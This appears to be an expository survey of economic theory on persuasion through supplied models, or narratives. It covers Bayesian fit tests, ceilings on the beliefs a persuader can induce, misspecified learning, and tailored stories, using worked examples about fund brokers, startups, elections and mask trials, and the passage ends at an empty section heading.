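# Persuasion by Supplied Models and Competing Narratives, and the Exploitation of Learners Who Hold Wrong Models

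## What does it mean to persuade with a model instead of with information?

Model persuasion means changing people's beliefs by offering them a new way to interpret facts they already have. Economists began building formal theories of it in the late 2010s, as part of a wider interest in how people reason with wrong or incomplete models of the world.

The Iowa caucuses traditionally open the contest for a U.S. party's presidential nomination, and a candidate who does badly there must keep donors from leaving before the New Hampshire primary. The candidate cannot hide the result, so the campaign gives donors a way to interpret it: "They pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire." Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) use this line as one of the opening examples in *Using Models to Persuade*. The line makes a claim about how votes in Iowa relate to later success, without adding any information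 about the votes themselves. A donor who accepts the claim has no reason to stop giving because of the Iowa result.

Similar disputes come up at work and in economic policy. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, mention a worker who gets a low bonus and can blame either too little effort or a hostile manager. Only the second explanation is a reason to look for another job. They also mention a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight.

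According to Barron and Fries (2024) in *Narrative Persuasion*, economists had usually traced persuasion to expertise, where a listener changes her mind because she thinks the speaker knows facts that she does not. That account does not cover the donors, who know the Iowa result as well as the candidate does but may lack a good story about it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but would struggle to write one.

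### Beliefs, models and fit

The theory describes a persuader, who proposes a way to read the data, and a receiver, who hears the proposal, forms a belief and acts on it. The receiver wants to learn an unknown fact, the state. Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states before she interprets the data, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. What connects them is a model, which in this literature has a narrow meaning: a rule giving the probability of each possible set of data in each state. Statisticians call such a rule a likelihood function. Bayes' rule then fixes the posterior:

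P(state | data) = P(data | state) × P(state) / P(data)

The denominator, P(data), is the total probability of the data, added up over all the states.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of Pat, who is thinking of investing in an actively managed fund. The fund is either good, meaning that it will beat a passive index fund, or bad. Pat's prior is that 20% of such funds are good. This fund had high returns last year, and Pat believes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time. Out of 100 such funds, 15 of the 20 good ones and 20 of the 80 bad ones would have high returns. Pat's posterior that this fund is good is therefore 15/35, or 43%. Pat invests only if that probability is at least 50%, and so stays out.

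Now suppose a broker who wants the sale tells Pat that good funds always have a high year, while bad funds still have one a quarter of the time. Under this model, all 20 good funds have a high year, along with the same 20 bad ones. The posterior probability that the fund is good is 20/40, or 50%, so Pat invests. The broker has changed only the likelihoods, without disputing last year's return or the share of funds that are good.

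The totals in the two calculations, 35% and 40%, are the fits of the two models. A model's fit is the probability it gives to the data that occurred, averaged over the receiver's prior.

Fit = sum over states of P(data | state, model) × P(state)

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a receiver adopts a proposed model if it fits the data at least as well as her default model, the one she would use if nobody proposed another.

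Such a standard does not automatically favour the model with the most adjustable parts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show why with an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed. In the simpler model, a single success rate governs both startups and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the more flexible model, each startup has its own rate, independent of the other. If θ is a success rate, the fit of the simpler model is the average of (1 − θ)² over all values of θ between 0 and 1, which is 1/3. The fit of the flexible model is the square of the average of (1 − θ), which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

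The simple model wins because under it the first failure is evidence about the second startup. The first failure has probability 1/2, but once it has happened, low success rates look more likely and the chance of another failure rises to 2/3. The probability of both failures is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Under the flexible model, the first failure doesn't change the chance of a second.

The ranking depends on the data, though. If the entrepreneur had succeeded once and then failed, the simple model's fit would have been 1/6, below the flexible model's 1/4. The flexible model has the same fit whatever happens because it gives all four possible histories equal probability. Averaging over the prior also doesn't stop a persuader who already knows the data from designing a model to fit it. A model that makes the two failures that actually occurred certain, whatever the entrepreneur's quality,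 has a fit of 1.

### Choosing the data or choosing the model

Most of the economics of persuasion holds the receiver's model fixed and lets the persuader control the data. In theories of disclosure, the persuader has some facts and decides which to reveal. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the persuader decide what information is produced.

Their main example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law obliges him to report the full outcome. The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30% of the time if an investigation uncovered the whole truth. The prosecutor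 does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees that result puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts, so 60 defendants in 100 go to prison. Convicting is reasonable even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor by requiring the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to her prior. Here her posterior is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, because some investigation can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. The judge is no worse off, since her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, as they would have been if she had acquitted everyone.

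With model persuasion the receiver loses both protections. The persuader speaks after the data are in and can fit the model to them. A broker with one flattering interpretation for a good year and another for a bad year can raise Pat's opinion of the fund in either case, so the posteriors average to more than the prior. The receiver can also end up worse off. If Pat's default model was the true one, any model that replaces it leads Pat astray on average. But a receiver who starts with no useful model can benefit. A patient who cannot read a test result may learn a good deal from a doctor's interpretation, even a slanted one.

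A court case can involve both kinds of persuasion. Choosing which tests to run is information persuasion. A closing argument is model persuasion, because the evidence has already been presented and the lawyers can only argue about what it means.

### Learning with a wrong model

A donor who wrongly dismisses Iowa now holds a misspecified model, one that does not contain the process that produced the data. A family of models can also be misspecified. Someone who tosses a coin to learn its bias is choosing among many models, one for each possible bias, and the family is misspecified if it leaves out the true bias.

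More data will not correct a model that excludes the truth. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who admits only four possible probabilities of heads (25%, 30%, 60% and 90%). As the tosses pile up, the learner becomes practically certain that the answer is 60%, the permitted value closest to the truth. The distance from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the model's probability for it, averaged over observations as they really occur. If the learner admits only 25% and 75%, the two are equally close to the truth, and the learner's belief swings for ever between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

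Unlike coin tosses, much of the data people learn from depends on their own actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the result to that case. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts optimally given her beliefs, and her beliefs put weight only on the models in her family that come closest to the data her actions help to generate. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students, though neither affects performance. Students tend to do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, because luck does not repeat itself. The instructor's model ignores this. She criticises after poor work, sees improvement, and concludes that criticism helps, while praise seems to do harm. So she criticises more than she should, and what she sees keeps appearing to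 confirm her beliefs. Behaviour does not always settle, however. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a monopolist with a wrong model of demand and two prices to choose from, who can never settle on either because steady sales at one price make the other look more profitable.

### Causal graphs

People usually explain events by saying what caused what. They seldom state a likelihood function, which is hard to keep in mind. A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram of such causal claims. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its starting point. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside, with everything else held fixed, may change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1980s, and according to Ambuehl and colleagues, the economist Ran Spiegler brought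 it into economics in 2016.

Take a firm that advertises heavily every December and sells a great deal every December, another of their examples. The truth may be this:

advertising ← December → sales

In one causal graph, the holiday season prompts the campaign and also brings in the shoppers, and the campaign has no effect on sales. The marketing department may prefer a chain, in which December leads to advertising and advertising leads to sales. If the firm has never skipped a December campaign or run one in June, it cannot tell from its records which graph is right. The difference matters because, if the first graph is right, the firm could cancel the campaign without losing sales.

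A causal graph specifies less than a likelihood function, because it shows which variables depend directly on which but not how strongly. Anyone who believes the graph must estimate those strengths from the data. Barron and Fries describe likelihood functions and causal graphs as the two formal versions of a "narrative" that have begun to gain attention in economics. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use likelihood functions and ask which story fits the data. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler use graphs, and in their theory people lean towards the story under which they expect a better future.

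### Supplying a wrong model and profiting from one

The candidate and the broker both supply someone else with a model. Much exploitation doesn't require this, because the victim already holds the wrong model and the other party only has to notice. Esponda and Pouzo mention consumers who treat a price schedule as linear when it is not, and so respond to the average price instead of the price of the next unit. Suppose an electricity company charges 10 cents a unit for the first 100 units and 30 cents after that. A household that uses 200 units pays 20 cents on average, and if it goes by the average, it will run the heater as though another unit cost 20 cents when it actually costs 30. The company has not lied and may have printed the whole tariff on the bill.

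Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish their work from most research on misspecified learning, which takes the wrong model as given in this way. A persuader has to offer a model that the receiver finds more convincing than what she already believes. The electricity company doesn't have to convince anyone, but it earns the extra profit only until the household learns from experience that it is mistaken. The mistake may last for years, since every bill confirms the average.

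## What can a persuader make people believe when everyone sees the same data?

How far the broker can move Pat's beliefs depends on how well Pat's own interpretation explains last year's return. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use this relationship to derive an exact limit on what a persuader can make anyone believe.

### The order of moves

The persuader and the receiver start with the same prior and see the same data. The persuader, who knows the true model, then proposes a model from the set the receiver is willing to consider. The receiver adopts it if it fits the data at least as well as her default model. She then updates her beliefs using whichever model she holds and takes the action that is best for her given those beliefs. The persuader can foresee this, so among the models she would adopt, he proposes the one that leads to the action he wants most.

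The persuader cannot simply tell the receiver that her prior is wrong. If she has no interpretation of her own, like the patient with the test result, her default has a fit close to zero, and she will adopt any model she is willing to entertain. Persuasion often works even at the other extreme, where her default is the true model, perhaps because a watchdog or an academic has explained it to her.

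### Five startups

An entrepreneur has failed twice and then succeeded three times, and an investor wants to know the chance that the next startup will succeed. Her prior is that the entrepreneur's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By default she assumes that the rate was the same for all five startups, which is true. The right estimate after S successes in K attempts is then (S + 1)/(K + 2), which here is 4/7, or 57%.

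The persuader wants her to invest, so he tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure and now has a new success rate unrelated to the old one. If she believes him, only the last three startups count, and her estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%. Discarding more of the record would lower the estimate, since the last two successes alone would give 75%.

The investor checks the fit of each model, writing θ for a success rate:

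True model: average of (1 − θ)²θ³ = 1/60, or 0.017

Persuader's model: average of (1 − θ)² × average of θ³ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 0.083

She adopts the false model because it fits the data five times as well. No single success rate makes both a run of failures and a run of successes likely, but the false model allows a low rate for the first run and a high rate for the second.

So far the investor has considered only models with a break in the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also study a receiver who is "maximally open to persuasion", meaning that she will entertain any likelihood function. In the persuader's best model for this receiver, entrepreneurs with a success rate above some cutoff are certain to fail twice and then succeed three times, and entrepreneurs below the cutoff never have that record. The fit of this model is the share of entrepreneurs above the cutoff, so he can raise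 the cutoff until only the top sixtieth are left. The investor concludes that the success rate lies between 59/60 and 1, and her estimate is about 99%.

A persuader would not try this on a real investor, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that such openness is unrealistic. They assume it to separate the limit set by the fit test from the limits on what a particular person will listen to.

### Why a good fit leaves beliefs where they were

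The fit test limits the persuader because a model that changes beliefs a great deal cannot also fit the data very well. The change in beliefs is called movement, defined as the largest ratio of posterior to prior probability across all states. If Pat's belief that the fund is good rises from 20% to 50%, the movement is 2.5. Among all models that lead to a given posterior, the best possible fit is exactly 1/movement.

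The proof takes a few lines. Write p(ω) for the prior probability of a state ω, q(ω) for the posterior the persuader is aiming at, and F for the fit of his model. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the likelihoods he needs:

P(data | ω) = F × q(ω) / p(ω)

The left-hand side is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, which means F can't exceed p(ω)/q(ω) for any state. This limit is lowest for the state whose probability has grown by the largest factor, where it equals 1/movement. The persuader can reach it by setting F equal to 1/movement and calculating the likelihoods from the equation, since none of them exceeds 1.

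If a model fits the data perfectly, the data were certain to appear in every state. They therefore don't help the receiver tell one state from another, and her beliefs stay at her prior. To move her beliefs far, the persuader has to claim that the data would have been unlikely in the states he wants her to rule out, which lowers the model's fit.

Since the receiver adopts a model only if F is at least as large as the fit of her default, there is a ceiling on every belief:

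q(ω) ≤ p(ω) / fit of the default, for every state ω

If the receiver is open enough, the persuader can reach this ceiling and lead her to any posterior that satisfies the condition. The persuader does this by setting F in the equation above to the fit of the receiver's default model.

This is why a persuader cannot use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. If the fan thinks one player in a million has that talent and expects 70% of free throws to go in, the persuader can raise the fan's belief that this player has it to at most 1.4 in a million.

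### What the broker can sell to Pat

Pat's prior is that 20% of funds are good, and Pat's default gives last year's high return a fit of 35%. The ceiling is therefore 20/35, or 57%, which is above the 50% Pat needs to invest. In the model that reaches this ceiling, good funds always have a high year and bad funds have one 18.75% of the time.

The broker loses the sale if he claims too much. Suppose he says that a high year proves a fund is good. High years would then be as rare as good funds, so his model's fit would be only 20%. Pat knows that high years are more common than that and keeps the default.

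The ceiling changes with Pat's prior and with the data:

| Pat's prior | Last year's return | Fit of default | Belief under default | Highest reachable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | High | 35% | 43% | 57% |
| 10% | High | 30% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | Low | 65% | 8% | 31% |

If Pat's prior were 10%, no argument about last year's return would sell the fund. With a prior of 20%, the broker cannot make the sale after a low year, but he can still leave Pat more optimistic than before the return came in. Suppose Pat's default is the true model, so that high years come 35% of the time and low years 65%. A broker who always reaches the ceiling will then raise Pat's average belief to 40%, twice the prior.

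### Who is easy to persuade

Because the ceiling is the prior divided by the default's fit, people are easiest to persuade about events their default explains poorly. Suppose Pat's default also allows for very high returns, which good funds have 15% of the time and bad funds 5% of the time. A very high return is no better a sign of quality than an ordinary high one, but it is much rarer, so the default's fit is only 7%. The broker can now say that a very high return proves the fund is good. That claim has a fit of 20%, so Pat accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

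Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the same reasoning outside finance. A driver who thinks red lights mean stop has a model that fits nearly everything she sees at junctions, so nobody will talk her out of it. Someone who believes the climate is warming is easier to persuade that the warming has paused when the past month was unusually cold than when it was unusually warm. A voter who thought a candidate competent will readily accept that a bad gaffe meant nothing, because that excuse reconciles the gaffe with what she believed.

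Persuasion also depends on which models a receiver will consider. Few people would consider the idea that growing old reduces the risk of death, but most will listen to a new theory about the health effects of a particular food.

More data can help or hurt the persuader, depending on whether the data are open to interpretation. Suppose clear evidence, which the receiver will read only one way, has left her 99.9% sure of the truth. She then sees ten more results that, under her default model, are uninformative, like tosses of a fair coin. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The ceiling on her false belief is 0.1% multiplied by 1,024, which is more than 100%, so a persuader who is free to propose any model can make her certain of something false.

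If the clear evidence is held fixed, enough ambiguous data will let the persuader lead a fully open receiver to any belief that the clear evidence does not rule out. The persuader can no longer induce a given false belief once enough clear evidence is added to a fixed set of ambiguous data. For example, a candidate and her opponents can interpret her long political career in many ways, but no interpretation will make her eligible to be President of the United States if she is 29.

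### When the true model is on offer

In the startup example, the investor began with the true model and gave it up. This happens most easily when outcomes are mostly luck, because the true model then gives a low probability to whatever happened. The persuader can look for an accidental pattern in the data and propose a model that makes that pattern likely.

In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam show how this works with technical analysis, the practice of predicting share prices from past price patterns. A common version assumes that a share has a "support" price, from which it tends to rise, and a "resistance" price, from which it tends to fall. In one example, a price starts at 3, rises to 4, falls to 3 and then 2, and rises back to 3. If prices are random, each move has a probability of one half. After seeing these prices, an analyst claims that the support is at 2 and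 the resistance at 4, and that after the price touches either level, each move in the predicted direction has a probability of 75%. Three of the four moves go the predicted way. With a prior of one third on each of three possible states, the fit is 0.07 for the analyst's model and 0.02 for the random one. A model built the same way for Amazon's share price over three weeks of January 2019 fits more than four times as well as the random model and predicts a rise.

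They also simulated receivers much less gullible than the fully open one. In each run a coin was tossed 100 times, and the persuader could say only how many of the most recent tosses counted. The receivers' default was the true model, in which every toss counted. The persuader still raised their estimates of the chance of heads substantially, above all for coins close to fair. Having the true model protected receivers when heads were rare, because it fit the data better than models based on a very short lucky streak, but it gave them little protection otherwise.

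Longer records made the average error larger because they contained more streaks for the persuader to choose from. But if he could discard only the first one, two or three tosses, more data would make his influence disappear.

Investment advertisements often warn that past performance is no guide to future results. The warning gives Pat the true model, or something close to it, but if the broker's model fits last year's return better, Pat will reject the warning and keep the broker's model. Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, studies an honest supplier of data whose audience also hears from a biased narrator, and finds that full disclosure can backfire, so the supplier may do better by telling people less.

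### Receivers with models of their own

All these results assume that receivers can judge models but not invent them. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz 2024) offers a possible reason. Suppose a lawyer has a list of facts and wants to know whether some selection of them would raise a juror's belief in a claim above a certain level. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so the lawyer may have to consider whole selections, and 30 facts allow more than a billion. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. He treats choosing a model for facts that everyone already knows as an equivalent problem.

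The proof concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz points out that some persuasion is easy. The proof helps to explain why people pay lawyers to make sense of a complicated trial. It explains much less of the investor's helplessness, because a record of five startups can be split at only four points and she could try them all.

People also invent explanations and pass them on. *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2022) allows for this by letting each person think of one alternative to the default model. Each person then hears the models of the people she talks to and adopts the one that best fits the data.

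In one example, the left-leaning candidate wins an election and there is no official evidence of fraud. Before the vote, right-leaning voters gave a 12.5% probability to a fair win by the left and 37.5% to an unfair one. The true model is that the absence of evidence shows the election was fair. Its fit is 12.5%, the probability these voters gave to a fair win by the left. A rival model is that the system is rigged to hide any fraud by the left, so a left-wing victory would look clean whether it was fair or not. Its fit is 50%, the total probability they gave to a win by the left. If enough voters talk to each other, right-leaning voters adopt the rigged-election model and put the chance that the election was fair at 25%, the same chance they would have given before the vote to a left-wing victory being fair.

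So the ability to invent models makes people harder to persuade without making them better informed. Anyone who wants to change their minds, even by telling them the truth, has to offer a better explanation than any already in circulation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a pattern consistent with this on a social network for investors. Users who were optimistic about a company became less so after disappointing earnings but soon returned to their earlier view, which is also roughly what we would expect if they were just stubborn.

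### Receivers who distrust the persuader

Pat might also ask why the broker is so keen on this fund. In the basic theory receivers ignore such motives, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite evidence that real people make too little allowance for them. They also work out what happens if a receiver marks down the fit of any model that serves the persuader's interest. If she takes off a fraction σ, the ceiling on each belief falls by the same fraction:

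q(ω) ≤ (1 − σ) × p(ω) / fit of the default

Any discount σ above 12.5% is enough to protect Pat, because the ceiling was 57% and the broker needs 50% to make the sale. The investor in the startup needs a much larger discount. The persuader's model fits her data five times as well as the true model, so she would still adopt it after taking 80% off its fit. A fixed discount protects people who have little data, but it soon stops working as the number of results to explain grows.

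Suspicion can also hurt the receiver, because the persuader may be right. A very sceptical receiver adopts a model that suits the persuader only if it keeps her beliefs close to her prior. A patient this sceptical would refuse a necessary operation because the surgeon would be paid for it.

### Receivers who average

A receiver may also hesitate to stake everything on one model. In their 2020 working paper, though not in the published appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a receiver who keeps both her default and the persuader's model and weights each by its fit. With two states, the highest belief she can reach is:

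p(ω) × (1 + P(data | ω, default)) / (p(ω) + fit of the default)

For Pat this is 0.2 × 1.75 / 0.55, or 64%. The ceiling was 57% before, so averaging makes Pat easier to persuade. The broker can now go back to the claim that a high year proves the fund is good. That claim fit too poorly to persuade Pat when Pat kept only the better model, but with averaging Pat gives it a weight of 36%. Under the claim's model, the fund is certain to be good.

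Averaging across explanations helps Pat when his default explanation fits the data badly. After the very high return, the broker could make Pat certain, but only 85% confident if Pat averages. For the investor who considers only breaks in the record, averaging lowers the estimate after persuasion from 80% to 76%. These changes are modest, so the objection that real people weigh several explanations at once does not seriously damage the theory.

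### New data and revised stories

People might discover that a model is false as more data arrive. In his business book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins examined eleven companies whose shares had begun to do much better than the market, and credited their success to factors such as humble managers and a culture of discipline. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare a model in which the companies changed when Collins thought they did with one in which their average return was the same all along. The first model fits the data Collins had more than eight times as well, but he had chosen the companies for their returns. With almost twenty more years of data, it fits 23% worse than the second.

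Two of the companies in Jim Collins's *Good to Great*, Circuit City and Fannie Mae, failed. Collins replied that a healthy diet is still healthy even if some people give it up, and he wrote another book about how great companies fall. *Good to Great* was still among the five bestselling business books in 2016–17.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam study such revisions by letting the persuader speak twice, once after each of two results. The receiver acts only at the end. Holding the persuader to his first statement does not restrain him, because he can begin by saying that the first result was bound to happen and that nobody can learn anything from it yet. No later result contradicts this, and he ends up as well off as if he had waited to speak until the second result.

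Alternatively, the persuader's first model may become the receiver's new default. Suppose an entrepreneur's first startup fails, and the persuader offers a model in which a second failure is impossible. If the second startup fails anyway, the receiver's default has a fit of zero, and he can bring her estimate of the success rate as close to 100% as he likes. If it succeeds, he can bring her estimate only to 75%, when he could have brought it to 92% by waiting. After one failure, another is twice as likely as a success, so offering the early model brings her estimate to 92% on average, compared with 86% if he speaks only once.

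A first model can also change the receiver's prior. Suppose she believes that a coin either always lands heads, with a prior probability of 40%, or always lands tails. After two tails, a persuader who speaks once can raise her belief in heads to 40/60, or 67%. If he also speaks after the first toss, he can raise it to 67% then. She now expects heads, so the second tail surprises her, and he can use that surprise to make her certain that the coin always lands heads.

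In all these versions the persuader offers his model after everyone has seen the data. If he had to keep the same model as new data came in, people could check it against those data, as they could check Collins's claims against twenty years of share prices. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect this to weaken persuasion without ending it, but they leave the analysis for later work.

### The models he could have proposed

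All of these extensions still assume that the receiver never allows for the persuader having chosen his model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this assumption crucial, and defend it by pointing out that social scientists have only recently begun to register their hypotheses in advance and still struggle to correct for the number of patterns they might have found.

The allowance can substantially reduce the persuader's gain. Suppose the investor gives half of her initial belief to the model in which one success rate governs all five startups, and divides the other half equally among the four models in which the rate changed at some point. If she then weights all five models by how well they fit, her estimate is 70%. That is still above the 57% she would reach under the true model, but the persuader's gain falls from 23 percentage points to 13. She would discount the model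 that took her to 99% much more heavily, because he could have built one like it for any of the 32 records that five startups can produce. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention in a footnote that receivers might give some models less weight from the start, but they don't work out how far that would lower the ceiling.

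## What changes when the persuader speaks before the data arrive or also chooses the data?

So far the persuader has seen the data before choosing his model, but that isn't always possible or wise. A politician who first alleges fraud on the night he loses may sound like a sore loser, and a financial adviser may never learn which past gains and losses a client has in mind. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a persuader who has to speak without knowing what the receiver will see. He offers several models at once, each built to fit best after a different observation. Once the data arrive, the receiver adopts whichever model fits them best.

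### An election with two stories

Suppose a voter gives a politician a 30% chance of being the rightful winner of an election. She will accept him as president if, after the result, she puts that chance at 50% or more. Officials will declare either that he won or that he lost. Before the vote, his party spreads two stories about how they count:

| Story | Chance of a declared win if he is the rightful winner | Chance of a declared win if he is not |
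|---|---|---|
| Sloppy count | 100% | 3/7, or 43% |
| Rigged count | 0% | 4/7, or 57% |

The sloppy-count story gives a declared win a fit of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and a declared loss a fit of 0.4. The rigged-count story reverses these fits. The voter therefore adopts the sloppy-count story if officials declare a win and the rigged-count story if they declare a loss. Her posterior is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, in both cases, and she accepts him as president either way.

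Neither story alone would raise the voter's belief on average. If she believed only in the sloppy count, she would expect to end at 50% with probability 0.6 and at zero with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior of 30%. But each story has a result that counts against the politician, and the voter switches to the other story when that result occurs. Her beliefs are Bayes-inconsistent because they rise whatever the officials declare. If she could foresee this, Bayes' rule would require her to believe 50% already.

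### How far tailored stories can go

The two stories compete with each other, and this limits the party. Write F(win) for the fit of the story meant for a declared win, and F(loss) for the fit of the story meant for a declared loss. Any story's probabilities for the two results sum to 1, so the story meant for a loss gives a declared win a probability of 1 − F(loss). The voter uses each story after the intended result only if F(win) ≥ 1 − F(loss) and F(loss) ≥ 1 − F(win). Both inequalities amount to the same condition:

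F(win) + F(loss) ≥ 1

The best fit for any posterior is 1/movement, so the party can produce a pair of posteriors if and only if the two values of 1/movement sum to at least 1. In the example they sum to 1.2, so the party could move the voter's beliefs further. It could bring her to 60% after either result. It could also make her certain after a declared win, but then it could bring her to at most 43% after a declared loss.

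Aina proves a general version for any number of states and observations. A set of posteriors is reachable if and only if the harmonic mean of their movements is at most the number of possible observations. The harmonic mean is the number of possible observations divided by the sum of the 1/movement terms, so the theorem again requires that sum to be at least 1.

The condition is easier to meet when more observations are possible. If officials could declare a clear win, a narrow win, a narrow loss or a clear loss, the party could lead this voter to any beliefs. This is possible whenever the receiver's prior for every state is at least 1 divided by the number of possible observations, and here the voter's lower prior, 30%, exceeds 25%. With only two possible results, the party could do this only if her prior were exactly 50%.

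The party can get the same freedom by inventing a result that will never happen. Suppose both stories say that a court will annul the election 60% of the time if the politician is not the rightful winner. In the story meant for a declared win, officials always declare a win if he is the rightful winner, and declare a loss if he is not and the court does not annul the election. The story meant for a declared loss swaps the two declarations. After a declared win, the intended story has a fit of 0.30 and its rival 0.28, so the voter adopts the intended story and becomes certain that the politician is the rightful winner. The same happens after a declared loss.

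If the receiver has a default model, the upper limit on her belief after each observation is the same one Schwartzstein and Sunderam found for a persuader who speaks afterwards, so the persuader loses nothing by speaking early. The default's fits sum to 1 across the possible observations, so stories will satisfy the condition if they fit each observation exactly as well as the default does. Pat's broker could make both of his pitches before the year began and still raise Pat's opinion of the fund just as far.

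Stories that work on one person can backfire on another. In one of Aina's examples, an adviser tells investors both that a market that has done well will keep rising and that a market that has done badly is due to recover. In its extreme form, the first claim implies that good returns are always followed by a rise and bad returns by a fall, and the second implies the reverse. An investor who initially thought a rise 70% likely becomes certain of it, whatever past returns she sees. One who thought it 30% likely becomes certain of a fall, because the claim that best fits the returns always predicts a fall.

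Aina sees a similar split in the 2020 U.S. presidential election. Donald Trump had repeatedly cast doubt on postal voting before the election. Democrats were 11 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be confident before the vote that officials would count their own vote accurately, and the gap grew to 52 points afterwards. Republicans also trusted their own state's count much less where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won. Supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence in the count, but the gap was much wider than in earlier elections. Wishful thinking could produce the same pattern, and Aina calls the evidence only suggestive.

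### Running the study and explaining it

In these examples the persuader does not control the data. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (Ichihashi and Meng, 2021) lets him choose the experiment as well as interpret its result. The receiver knows how the experiment worked, so her default is the true model, but she will drop it for the persuader's interpretation if that fits the result at least as well.

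Ichihashi and Meng have to rule out interpretations that reverse the meaning of a result, because otherwise the persuader could prove anything. Suppose a health agency wants people to wear masks, and the public gives a 25% chance that masks work. The agency could roll a die and, if it showed a four, announce that the die always lands on four if masks work and never does otherwise. That claim would fit the roll better than the truth does, with a fit of 25% against one in six. They therefore assume that the agency can play down a negative result, which medical researchers call "spin", but cannot present it as evidence that masks work.

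Spin can leave the public better off, because it makes the agency more willing to run an informative trial. Suppose the share of people who wear a mask is the square root of the probability they give to masks working. With no trial, that probability is 25% and half of people wear one. If the agency ran a conclusive trial and could not spin the result, everyone would wear a mask in the 25% of cases where masks work and nobody would in the other 75%. Average use would fall from 50% to 25%, so the agency would not run the trial.

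An agency that can spin the result will run the trial. After a negative result, it says that the trial would have come out negative whether or not masks worked. This claim has a fit of 100%, against 75% for the truth, so people return to their prior and half of them wear masks. Average use rises from 50% to 62.5%, because the trial raises use to 100% when masks work and leaves it at 50% when they don't.

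Ichihashi and Meng prove that the public gains from spin whenever mask-wearing rises with confidence at a decreasing rate, as it does here. If it rises at an increasing rate, the agency would run a conclusive trial even if it couldn't spin the result, so spin only harms the public. They also show that with two states, the power to interpret never leads the persuader to choose a less informative experiment, but with three states it can. He may choose an experiment that cannot distinguish a terrible state from a fairly good one, because an ambiguous result is easier to explain away than clear evidence of the terrible state.

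News outlets also supply both facts and explanations. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) find that false narratives and biased information reinforce each other.

### An honest researcher and a biased narrator

In Jain's example, an honest researcher decides what evidence to produce about an immigration policy, and a politician who wants the policy whatever its effects then interprets that evidence. A voter initially thinks the policy has a 40% chance of being good, and she supports it only if her estimate reaches 50%. With no evidence, she opposes the policy and is right 60% of the time.

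Suppose the researcher's evidence always reveals the truth. When it is unfavourable, which happens 60% of the time, the politician says that such evidence always appears if the policy is good and appears two thirds of the time if it is bad. His model has a fit of 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the researcher's, and it raises the voter's belief that the policy is good to 50%. When the evidence is favourable, he doesn't need to distort it. The voter therefore supports the policy every time and is right only 40% of the time, so full disclosure leaves her worse off than no disclosure.

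Unfavourable evidence is too rare under the researcher's model to protect the voter. Any model that brings her from 40% to 50% has a fit of at most 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so the researcher can protect her by making unfavourable evidence appear 80% of the time. The best experiment always produces unfavourable evidence when the policy is bad and produces it half the time when the policy is good. The researcher's model then fits as well as any model the politician could use to persuade her, and Jain assumes that the voter sides with the researcher in a tie. After unfavourable evidence, she puts the chance that the policy is good at 25% and opposes it. After favourable evidence, she knows that it is good. She is right 80% of the time, even though the researcher deliberately chose an experiment that hides a good policy half the time.

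How much the researcher should disclose depends on the voter's prior. If the prior is one third or less, the researcher should disclose everything, because the politician can't explain away evidence that fully reveals the truth. If the prior is one half or more, no experiment helps, because the politician can say that whatever evidence appeared was bound to appear, and the voter keeps a prior that already favours the policy. Full disclosure is best at every prior if the voter knows which evidence is favourable and rejects any model that reverses it. Unfavourable evidence then cannot raise her belief above 40%.

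### Other ways of settling on a model

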